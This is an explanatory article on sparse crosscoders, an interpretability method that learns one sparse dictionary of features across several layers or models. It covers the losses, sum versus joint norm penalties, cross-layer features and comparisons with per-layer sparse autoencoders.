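# Sparse crosscoders: one dictionary of features for several layers or several models

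## Activations, features and sparse dictionaries

A sparse crosscoder is a tool for studying the inside of a neural network. It learns a single dictionary of recurring patterns from several layers of one network, or from several networks, so that researchers can follow a pattern from layer to layer or check whether two networks share it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most research in this field concerns language models, which are nearly always transformers.

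### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is in the thousands for large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the word "it" can come to carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron has one fixed output vector. The MLP's output is essentially the sum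 of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

Neither part overwrites the vector that comes in. Both add to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell-1$, then layer $\ell$ computes (leaving out some rescaling steps)

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running vector $h$ at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so the residual stream after layer $\ell$ equals the starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. A vector that layer 3 adds can therefore still be present at layer 30, unless a later layer adds its negative.

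The numbers at a given point in the network, for one token, form an activation vector. Researchers can collect activation vectors from the residual stream, the output of an MLP, or the same layer of two different models. Each such set of activations is a source for a crosscoder, meaning that the dictionary reads from it or tries to reconstruct it.

### Features as directions

An activation vector of several thousand numbers means nothing to a human reader as it stands. The usual way in is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, state roughly as follows. A concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space. The projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting $\phi$ changes the model's behaviour to match. A feature, on this view, is a property of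 the input that the network represents by such a direction. In the strong version of the hypothesis the whole activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of features,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i ,$$

with weights $\alpha_i$ that depend on the input. The weak version claims only that some concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues find decent evidence for the weak version, since simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off a model's activations and single directions can shift its behaviour. They also list counterexamples, among them features that interact nonlinearly, and they settle on calling the hypothesis a useful approximation.

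The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents far more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions that are all at right angles to one another, but when $d$ is several thousand, it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active on any one token, they interfere little with one another. However, a single neuron then takes part in many features and so responds to things that have no evident connection, which is called polysemanticity. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. If superposition explains such neurons, interpreting a network neuron by neuron won't work, and one has to recover the feature directions first.

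Superposition is contested. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI company Goodfire, that the field had misread its classic examples. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has doubts, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, because understanding part of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture.

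Sparse dictionaries can be useful whichever side of this dispute is right. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The residual stream also has no neurons of its own. No operation in the transformer singles out its coordinate axes, so a feature there may lie along any direction, and some method is needed to find it.

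### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for these directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. It takes an activation vector $a$ from one source, encodes it as a much longer list $f$ consisting mostly of zeros, and then reconstructs $a$ from that list:

$$f(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(a) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

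ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and its value on a given token is the latent's activation. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines when latent $i$ fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}$, is the latent's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. So $\hat a$ is a weighted sum of directions, the form that activations take under the linear representation hypothesis.

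A latent is a unit of the dictionary, whereas a feature is something in the model. Ideally latents match features, but training does not ensure this, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features people extract with SAEs may be illusory or play no causal role.

With more latents than dimensions, reconstruction alone is too easy a task, since countless dictionaries would do it perfectly. The requirement that few latents be active narrows the choice. The SAE loss, in the form that Lindsey and colleagues extend to crosscoders, is

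$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(a)\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction to give up for sparsity. The factor $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert$, the length of the decoder vector, closes a loophole. Without it, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction as it was and cut the penalty in half. (Some SAEs close the same loophole by fixing all decoder vectors at length one.)

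Ideally, the penalty would count the active latents, but a count changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient, so training penalises the sum of activations instead. This penalty also shrinks the activations. Suppose one latent, with a decoder vector of length one, has to supply a contribution of true size $c$. Minimising $(c-f)^2 + \lambda f$ over activations $f \ge 0$ gives $f = c - \lambda/2$ if $c > \lambda/2$, and $f = 0$ otherwise. An active latent's activation is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$, and contributions weaker than that are missing from the code. Shrinkage is a nuisance in an SAE, but it is a more serious problem in a crosscoder for two models, where it can produce false findings.

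TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and fix the number of active latents at $k$. The encoder computes all the activations, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. Training then minimises the reconstruction error, often with a small extra term to revive latents that have stopped firing. There is no penalty to shrink the surviving activations. The weakness of TopK is that a comma and the key word of a proof get the same number of active latents.

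BatchTopK relaxes the limit of $k$ activations per token by applying it to the batch as a whole. It keeps the $nk$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. With four tokens and $k=2$, it keeps eight activations, and the tokens might get four, two, one and one of them. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the selection within a batch, because otherwise a token's code would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

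### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder uses the same two equations, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on three language models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Transcoders make it easier to trace circuits, the chains of features through which a model reaches an output. When a transcoder latent in one layer feeds directly into a transcoder latent in a later layer, at the same token, its contribution is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of the earlier decoder vector with the later encoder vector. The activation changes with the input, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. SAEs on either side of an MLP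 don't allow this separation, because one latent influences the other through all the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Transcoder latents seemed no harder to interpret than SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer, without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's, a difference too small to mean much with samples of that size.

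### Measuring a dictionary

Several measures recur in the literature on all these dictionaries. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between activation vectors and their reconstructions. It depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and between models, so many papers report the fraction of variance explained:

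$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert a - \bar a \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean activation vector and the sums run over tokens. A value of 1 is perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than giving the mean every time.

Allowing more latents per token generally improves the reconstruction, so variance explained is hard to interpret without the L0. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore trained many dictionaries with different values of $\lambda$ and compared the whole curves of error against L0. They also measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token when the dictionary's output replaced the real MLP output. As a worst-case baseline, they replaced the MLP output with its average over the dataset.

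A dead latent is one that never or almost never fires over a long run of text. Dead latents take up room in the dictionary and contribute nothing, so a large dictionary may have far fewer working latents than its nominal size.

It is harder to score whether humans can interpret the living latents. A person can read through 50 latents by hand but not 50,000, so researchers use language models. One model reads the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a short description. A second model, the judge, uses that description to predict which of some further passages make the latent fire. The detection score is how often the judge is right. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies a test of this kind to neurons rather than latents, and reports 95% accuracy at telling passages where a neuron fires from random text. Random text makes the test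 easy, because a description as vague as "legal language" would separate contracts from most of the internet without specifying which legal passages make the neuron fire. A good score also does not prove that the network learned the feature in training, since dictionaries built on transformers with random weights can score well too.

We have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses a latent's direction, because these measures can't establish that. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to the model's activations during a run to see how the output changes. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what changes.

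### Where separate dictionaries fall short

An SAE handles one source, so a researcher who wants to understand a whole model can train one SAE per layer. But features persist in the residual stream, so several SAEs can learn the same feature. If an early layer establishes that the text is in French, that information may stay available for dozens of layers, and the SAE at each of them will use a latent to represent it.

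Lindsey and colleagues give a small hypothetical example. Two features are present from layer $L$ onwards, the MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third, and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. Training a separate SAE on each layer gives five latents for each of the first two features and three for the third, making 13 latents for three features. In a causal diagram of these latents, the one step of real computation is hard to see because most arrows only show a feature at one layer producing itself at the next.

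One could merge the duplicates afterwards, for example by grouping latents that fire on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random. Two runs can decompose the same activations differently, so a latent at one layer may correspond to two narrower ones at the next, or have no clear counterpart.

The same randomness causes more trouble when the aim is to compare two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it by further training. If a researcher trains an SAE on each, latent 512 in the first dictionary has nothing to do with latent 512 in the second. The researcher can run both models on the same text and pair latents with similar activations, but some will have no match. These unpaired latents look interesting because one in the chat model's dictionary might stand for something that the further training added. It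 might equally be an accident of that SAE's training, since two SAEs trained on the same model can also leave unpaired latents. A crosscoder avoids the pairing step by giving all its sources one list of latents from the start of training.

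## How a crosscoder joins several sources in one code

To share one list of latents, each source in a crosscoder has its own encoder and decoder matrices. Write $a^s(x)$ for the activation vector of source $s$ on token $x$. Lindsey and colleagues define the code as

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_s W^s_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a^s(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big)$$

and reconstruct each source from it with that source's decoder:

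$$\hat a^s(x) = W^s_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b^s_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

For each latent, the crosscoder adds up the contributions from all sources, which can be positive or negative, before applying the ReLU. The latent fires if this total, including its bias, is above zero. If the sources are layers of one model, all the vectors come from the same token position in a single run. If they are two models, both run on the same text, and each model supplies one vector per token. The vectors can differ in length because every source has its own matrices.

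Suppose a crosscoder reads two sources with two dimensions each. On some token, source 1 is $(2,0)$ and source 2 is $(0,1)$. One latent has encoder vectors $(0.4,0)$ and $(0,0.2)$ for sources 1 and 2 respectively, decoder vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and all biases are zero. Its activation is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.0$, and multiplying each decoder vector by 1.0 reconstructs both sources exactly. On a token where both sources are half as strong, the activation is 0.5 and the reconstruction is still exact.

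A single latent can't reconstruct both sources well when they don't scale together. Suppose source 1 is still $(2,0)$ but source 2 is $(0,0)$. The best activation for the latent is 0.8, which reconstructs the sources as $(1.6,0)$ and $(0,0.8)$, for a squared error of $0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80$. The error can't be lower because the latent has only one activation and always writes to the two sources in the ratio two to one. To describe such a token well, the crosscoder needs another latent that writes to source 1 alone.

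Summing the encoders also makes a code computed from only one source too weak. The latent in the example would reach only 0.2 if source 2 were the sole input. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to measure language change, calibrates the firing thresholds separately for each source because a threshold estimated from the joint code does not apply to a code from a single source.

Training minimises

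$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s \lVert a^s - \hat a^s \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_s \lVert W^s_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert .$$

With one source, the crosscoder loss is the SAE loss. Lindsey and colleagues treat SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the same family. Summing the encoders' outputs is equivalent to concatenating the sources' vectors and applying one wide encoder matrix. A crosscoder is therefore almost an SAE trained on the concatenated vector, except that its penalty measures the norm of each latent's decoder vector separately for each source.

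### Putting the sources on one scale

The loss adds up the errors of all the sources, so a source with large values can dominate it. Suppose source 1 in the example were ten times as large, $(20,0)$. An error of 10% in source 1 would then add 4 to the loss, while an error of 10% in source 2 would add 0.01. Most of the dictionary would go to describing source 1. The latent would also have decoder norms of 20 and 1, which would wrongly suggest that it belonged almost entirely to source 1. *ChronoLens* normalises its sources to prevent one from dominating the loss. Lindsey and colleagues normalise each layer separately before training, so that all layers contribute comparably to the loss. Normalisation is needed even within a single model because residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth.

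Rescaling can't help if one direction dominates within a source. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study the extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at certain tokens. These values can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction, and rescaling the whole layer doesn't change that share. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of inputs, including a pair of layers (12 and 16) and a pair of training checkpoints. When they retrained from different random starts, only 2–4% of the 50 latents that mattered most to the reconstruction reappeared, whether the crosscoder used one scale for both inputs or a separate scale for each. Removing the dominant direction from each input and adding it back to the output raised this to 82–93%. Doing the same with a random direction made no difference.

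An easier precaution is to leave out the first token of each text, where massive activations often occur. In Llama-3.1-8B this cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so it is worth checking the variance before relying on this.

### Sum of norms or joint norm

The latent in the worked example has decoder vectors of length 2 and 1, and the penalty multiplies its activation by the sum of these lengths, 3. One could instead concatenate the decoder vectors and multiply by the length of the result, $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$. An SAE trained on the concatenated sources would use this joint norm in its penalty. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that it might seem the natural choice, but they used the sum in all their experiments.

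Two latents could replace the single one, with one writing only to source 1 and the other only to source 2. If both fire at 1.0, the reconstruction is the same as before, and their total penalty is $2 + 1 = 3$ under either the sum or the joint norm. The single latent's penalty is also 3 under the sum, so the sum does not favor combining the two. Under the joint norm it is 2.24, about a quarter less. This reduction grows with the number of sources. A latent with a decoder vector of length 1 in each of 18 layers has a penalty of 18 under the sum and about 4.2 under the joint norm.

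Because the sparsity penalty sums a latent's decoder norms over all sources, a crosscoder's loss can be compared directly with the losses of separate SAEs. If one SAE per layer is trained with the same $\lambda$, and all their latents are combined in one crosscoder where each writes only to its own layer, the crosscoder's loss equals the sum of the SAEs' losses. If training brings the loss below that sum, the crosscoder has found a better reconstruction or a sparser code. With the joint norm, merging duplicate latents would lower the loss even if the description of each layer stayed the same.

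The sum also produces latents that write to only one source. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.5$ and that the latent in the example, firing at 1.0, could improve the reconstruction of a third source by writing to it. The ideal contribution has length 0.2. With a decoder vector of length $g$ in the right direction, the part of the loss that depends on $g$ is

$$(0.2 - g)^2 + 0.5\,g \quad \text{(sum)}, \qquad (0.2 - g)^2 + 0.5\sqrt{5 + g^2} \quad \text{(joint norm)}.$$

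For the sum, the minimum is at $g = 0$, because even a small step away from zero raises the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error. For the joint norm, the minimum is at about $g = 0.18$, because a small addition barely raises the penalty when the latent already has long decoder vectors elsewhere. The sum therefore sets weak decoder vectors to zero, while the joint norm keeps nearly all of them. Setting them to zero is desirable if the 0.2 was noise, but not if it was a weak trace of a feature that the third source has.

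In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm that the sum encourages latents exclusive to one model and that the joint norm does not produce them. Delisle and Tan compared the penalties using the same inputs and the same values of $\lambda$. They counted a latent as exclusive if one input accounted for less than a tenth of its total decoder norm.

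| Inputs | $\lambda$ | L0 with sum | L0 with joint norm | Exclusive latents with sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.001 | 2,707.5 | 3,044.8 | 28.0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.003 | 619.5 | 1,003.9 | 7.2% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.010 | 62.9 | 104.1 | 1.1% |
| Two checkpoints | 0.001 | 2,433.1 | 2,766.4 | 14.1% |
| Two checkpoints | 0.003 | 756.3 | 1,193.1 | 0.2% |
| Two checkpoints | 0.010 | 72.6 | 125.7 | 0.1% |

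The joint norm gave no exclusive latents in any run, and neither did TopK, which has no penalty on decoder norms. When both inputs were identical, the sum correctly gave none either. These figures come from a single random seed. Even so, the proportion of exclusive latents changes so much with $\lambda$ that their number can't depend on the two inputs alone. The largest proportions also come from codes that are hardly sparse, with thousands of active latents per token.

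Lindsey and colleagues find that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0 over all layers together. This makes sense because L0 counts an active latent once, however many sources it writes to, while the sum penalizes it for each source. The table shows lower L0 values for the sum because the sum is the heavier penalty at equal $\lambda$. A fair comparison would look at the error at equal L0. They suggest the joint norm for work that needs neither source-specific latents nor a comparison with SAEs.

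### What "the same feature" means

These equations don't require a latent's decoder vectors to be similar, and in the worked example they are at right angles. The sources share the latent's activation, so a crosscoder treats features in two sources as the same if they fire on the same inputs, whatever their directions.

An earlier method used the opposite definition. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted one dictionary to all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. They pooled the activation vectors from every layer and modelled each one as $a \approx \Phi\alpha$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are directions and $\alpha$ is a sparse list of non-negative coefficients. The directions are the same across layers, but each layer's vector has its own coefficients. To see where in the network a direction mattered, they plotted the average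 of its 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer. At layer 0, one direction responded most strongly to the word "left" in several senses. By layer 4, its strongest responses were all to "left" as a verb meaning "departed".

The dictionary of Yun and colleagues represents a feature by the same direction in every layer. It would therefore need two unconnected entries for the worked example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where a crosscoder needs one latent. This is an advantage if a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the ability to represent such changes as the critical difference between the methods.

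However, a crosscoder couldn't have described "left" in the same way. It gives each latent one activation per token, so it can't record that the latent's feature was weak at layer 0 and strong at layer 4 for one token but equally strong at both for another. A latent's strength varies between layers only through its decoder norms, which are the same for all tokens. Choosing a definition of "the same feature" is easier for two separately trained models. Their coordinates are unrelated, so comparing directions between them is meaningless, but we can still check whether features fire on the same inputs.

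This definition has difficulty with two distinct features that always occur together. Suppose model A represents "this text is a contract", model B represents "this text has numbered clauses", and in the training text all contracts, and only contracts, have numbered clauses. If the strengths of the two features are also proportional, one latent with a decoder vector in each model can reconstruct both. When the sparsity penalty sums the decoder norms across models, the penalty for this latent is no larger than for two separate ones. Merging the features also frees a latent for something else, so the crosscoder will tend to do it. A researcher would then mistake the merged latent for a shared concept because it writes to both models.

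A crosscoder's loss has no term that prevents a latent from representing different features in different sources. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) point out in *fmxcoders* that the reconstruction loss scores each layer separately, so nothing pushes a latent to represent the same feature at two layers.

More varied data would help separate the two features in the contracts example. A recipe with numbered paragraphs would activate model B's feature without model A's, and the merged latent would reconstruct the activations badly. But this helps only if such texts are common enough. In the worked example, the squared error is 0.80 when either source is active alone. If only one feature is active on one in twenty of the tokens where either occurs, the average error over those tokens is 0.04, compared with a squared length of 5 when both are present. A crosscoder with few latents to spare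 may well leave the features merged.

If two features fire together on every text, no amount of data will separate them. They could still have different effects, which one could test by steering each model along its own decoder vector and comparing the results. The crosscoder's loss is computed only from activations, so it doesn't measure those effects. I would therefore read "the same feature" in a crosscoder as a claim about when two features fire on the training text, and ask for separate evidence that they mean the same thing.

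The definition can also split one concept in two. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that a base model might have a feature for the assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model a similar feature that also responds to the user's prompt. They simulated this with synthetic activations, giving each feature a probability of firing in both models together, from 1 (always together) to 0 (independently in each). Features with a low probability came out as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for both models. They call the set-up a crude mock-up, but it shows that an exclusive latent can arise when both models have a concept but use it at different times.

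### The cost of adding sources

With $n$ sources of $d$ dimensions each and $F$ latents, a crosscoder has $2nFd$ weights in its encoders and decoders, plus $F + nd$ biases. Demou and colleagues point out that $n$ separate SAEs with $F$ latents each would have as many weights. One of their crosscoders has 16,384 latents and covers eight layers of Gemma 2 2B, a language model whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions. By the formula, this crosscoder has about 604 million weights, nearly a quarter of the size of the model itself.

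Training compute grows at the same rate. According to Lindsey and colleagues, training a crosscoder with $F$ latents on $L$ layers takes as much compute as training $L$ SAEs with $F$ latents each. If the SAEs have only $F$ latents in total, they need $L$ times less. Merging 18 copies of a latent into one leaves more room in the dictionary but saves no computation, because the merged latent still has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each of the 18 layers. The extra compute is therefore justified only if each crosscoder latent is more useful than an SAE latent.

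Training a crosscoder on a few sources takes a modest amount of compute. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on checkpoints of language models, using about 400 million tokens and one 80GB A100 graphics processor. Two-way comparisons converged in about 6 hours and three-way comparisons in closer to 12. Training time would have risen by only half if it grew in proportion to the parameter count, so convergence may be slower with three sources.

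Practitioners have found that cross-layer crosscoders are sensitive to the length of the decoder vectors at the start of training. This is probably because the gradient to a latent's encoder is proportional to the length of its decoder vectors, so latents with very short ones learn slowly. Very long decoder vectors make the first reconstructions poor and the penalty large. *Crosscoding Through Time* starts with random decoder vectors of norm 0.08 and raises $\lambda$ gradually to 2 over the first 5% of training, so that latents have time to become useful before the full penalty can stop them from activating. These settings may not suit other crosscoders. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how one normalises the sources, because doubling all activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty.

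## Latents that span layers, compared with a separate dictionary for each layer

Training a crosscoder on all the layers of a model takes a lot of compute, so it is worthwhile only if many features span layers. Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: features can persist in the residual stream, and neighbouring layers can compute a feature together.

### Persistence and cross-layer superposition

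In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, separate SAEs need 13 latents for three features because the features persist across layers. In the causal diagram, ten arrows connect a latent to its own copy in the next layer. Only the other four show computation, two for each layer whose MLP builds feature 3 from features 1 and 2. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents and two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

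Real collections of SAEs probably have the same problem. Gemma Scope, a public set of more than 400 SAEs, covers every layer of the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B at three points per layer. Many of its latents probably overlap, according to the Gemma Scope release as reported in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), so 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

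In the example, two MLPs build feature 3 jointly, which is the other reason to expect features that span layers. To see how this can happen, leave out attention and write the residual stream after two layers as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}\big(h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

The later MLP's input includes what the earlier one has added. But if that addition hardly affects the neurons that compute a feature, both MLPs work from practically the same input, and their outputs add up as if they were two halves of one wider MLP. Training could then split those neurons between the two layers. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, and they think it is quite natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps. A dictionary for the output of a single MLP would capture only part of such a feature.

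### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

To measure how much structure layers share, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder, whose latents can read from and write to every layer, on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. They also trained a separate SAE for each layer, with the same sparsity coefficient. At each compute budget, they varied the number of latents and training steps and picked the best number of latents.

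With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty, summed over the layers) than the 18 per-layer SAEs. This was expected, since a crosscoder can always copy the SAEs exactly. The size of the gap is more informative, because the crosscoder can only do better by using what the layers have in common. With 18,000 latents in total, each SAE has 1,000 for its own layer, while the crosscoder can use any of the 18,000 at any layer.

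At large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Each crosscoder latent takes 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE latent. If the layers had nothing in common, the crosscoder would need as many latents as all the SAEs together, and so roughly 18 times the compute. Sharing latents therefore makes up for most of the extra compute, but someone who only wants a good reconstruction of every layer will need less compute with SAEs.

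The crosscoder's clearest advantage was that it described the activity of the whole model with far fewer active latents than the 18 SAEs combined, for a similar reconstruction error. Lindsey and colleagues measured this by comparing the crosscoder's L0 with the sum of the SAEs' L0s. The loss doesn't show this advantage, because merging 18 copies of a latent into one reduces the number of active latents from 18 to 1 but leaves the summed penalty unchanged. The loss therefore measures how sparsely a dictionary describes each layer, rather than the model as a whole. A low total L0 helps someone who wants to follow a computation through many layers, but it does little for someone studying only layer 9, who wouldn't need to look at the duplicates in other layers anyway.

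This L0 comparison somewhat favors the crosscoder, because it counts duplicate SAE latents separately. Grouping SAE latents that fire together, if it worked, would also have reduced the SAEs' total L0. Merging latents lowers L0 even when they represent different features.

### How a latent changes from layer to layer

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 random latents across the 18 layers, rescaling each latent so that its largest norm was 1. For most latents, the norm peaked at one layer and fell on both sides, sometimes abruptly but more often gradually. Many had substantial norms at most or even all layers. Latents that peaked at a particular layer resembled those of an SAE trained on that layer and seemed about as easy to interpret, although the team did not test this systematically.

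Part of the fading may come from normalising each layer separately. If residual stream vectors typically double in length between layers 6 and 12, a feature whose vector stays the same will have half the normalised length at layer 12, so it will appear to fade.

The gradual rise before the peak could come from cross-layer superposition or from amplification. Suppose that, after correcting for scale, a latent has decoder norms of 0.6 at layer 5 and 1.0 at layer 6. The two MLPs may have computed the feature in parallel, contributing 0.6 and 0.4. Or layer 5 may have computed it alone, and layer 6 amplified the result. These two cases could produce the same activations on every token, so no dictionary trained on the activations could distinguish them, but an intervention could. If we remove layer 5's contribution from the input to the MLP in layer 6, that MLP should still add 0.4 in the parallel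 case and nothing in the amplification case. Lindsey and colleagues mention amplification as an alternative explanation and say that interpreting the gradual rise with confidence would ideally take circuit analysis.

The decoder directions also change across layers. Lindsey and colleagues chose several examples to show the range. One latent kept a fairly stable direction for as long as its norm was appreciable, while another persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. In a random sample of 36, most directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even where the norm remained high. A feature's direction would not change if the residual stream merely carried it forward, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that more than passive relaying is happening. They found a possible mechanism by training a crosscoder on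 the input and output of a single MLP layer. For latents with considerable norms on both sides, the input and output directions were positively correlated on average, but not strongly. The MLP may be writing many features along a new direction without otherwise altering them.

Another possible explanation for drift is that training fits a latent's decoder vector at each layer to whatever is present there when the latent fires, including anything that regularly accompanies the feature. Suppose a feature for French text lies along $(1,0)$ at layer 5 and stays there, but by layer 10 the model has added $(0,1)$, which makes French words more likely as the next token. If the two always occur together in equal strength, the best decoder vector at layer 10 is $(1,1)$, a turn of 45 degrees even though the original vector hasn't moved. Many such additions could have contributed to the drift in the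 2024 experiment.

A dictionary can also be trained without allowing any drift. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. As in the dictionary of Yun and colleagues, each latent has one direction for the whole model but its own activation at each layer. Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and then stay on. Over 10 million tokens, individual latents in the Pythia family of language models were active at many layers, but on any one token, most were active at a single layer. The variance in the layer at which a latent was active was only about 1–10% as large on a single token as over all tokens.

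Drift would produce this pattern if a feature turned away from one latent's fixed direction and towards another's. Lawson and colleagues tested part of this explanation by using a linear map for each layer, called a tuned lens, to translate its activations into approximately the final layer's coordinates. This made latents on a single token spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall finding stayed the same. A rotation common to all features therefore can't be the main explanation, though individual features may still rotate separately.

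Lawson and colleagues started with a design closer to a crosscoder, in which one code describes the concatenated layers, but abandoned it. One objection was that a single code can't show how a feature's activation changes across layers on a given token. They also questioned whether it makes sense to encode all layers jointly, since early layers mostly represent the token itself and later ones represent more of its context. The first objection is a real limitation of crosscoders. If a feature appears at layer 4 in some texts and at layer 9 in others, a crosscoder either needs several latents for it or reconstructs it with errors.

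Lindsey and colleagues tested "convolutional" crosscoders, which restrict each latent to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers. This could save compute, since most latents peak and fade. The windows ranged from $K=1$, which gives separate SAEs, to all 18 layers. The loss changed fairly linearly with window size, so no window gave most of the benefit for a fraction of the compute. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller global crosscoder with the same training compute. If most features had spanned about four layers, widening the window beyond four would have brought little improvement. The steady change fits the decoder profiles, in which some latents are narrow and others extend through the whole model.

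### Later comparisons with per-layer dictionaries

Demou and colleagues compared crosscoders with per-layer SAEs on eight middle layers of four language models. They measured reconstruction error and how well latents identified categories of text, such as the topic of a news article, in six classification tasks. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a category's members that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are correct.

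| Model | Error, SAEs | Error, crosscoder | Error, factorised crosscoder | F1, SAEs | F1, crosscoder | F1, factorised crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 |

The standard crosscoder reconstructed every model less accurately than the SAEs, and its latents were much worse at classification on three of the four models. The set-up differed from that of the 2024 experiment, which may be why this result appears to reverse the earlier one. The crosscoder had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active on an average token. Eight SAEs with the same settings would have 131,072 latents between them, with 512 active. The 2024 experiment gave both methods the same total number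 of latents, which is much harder for the SAEs.

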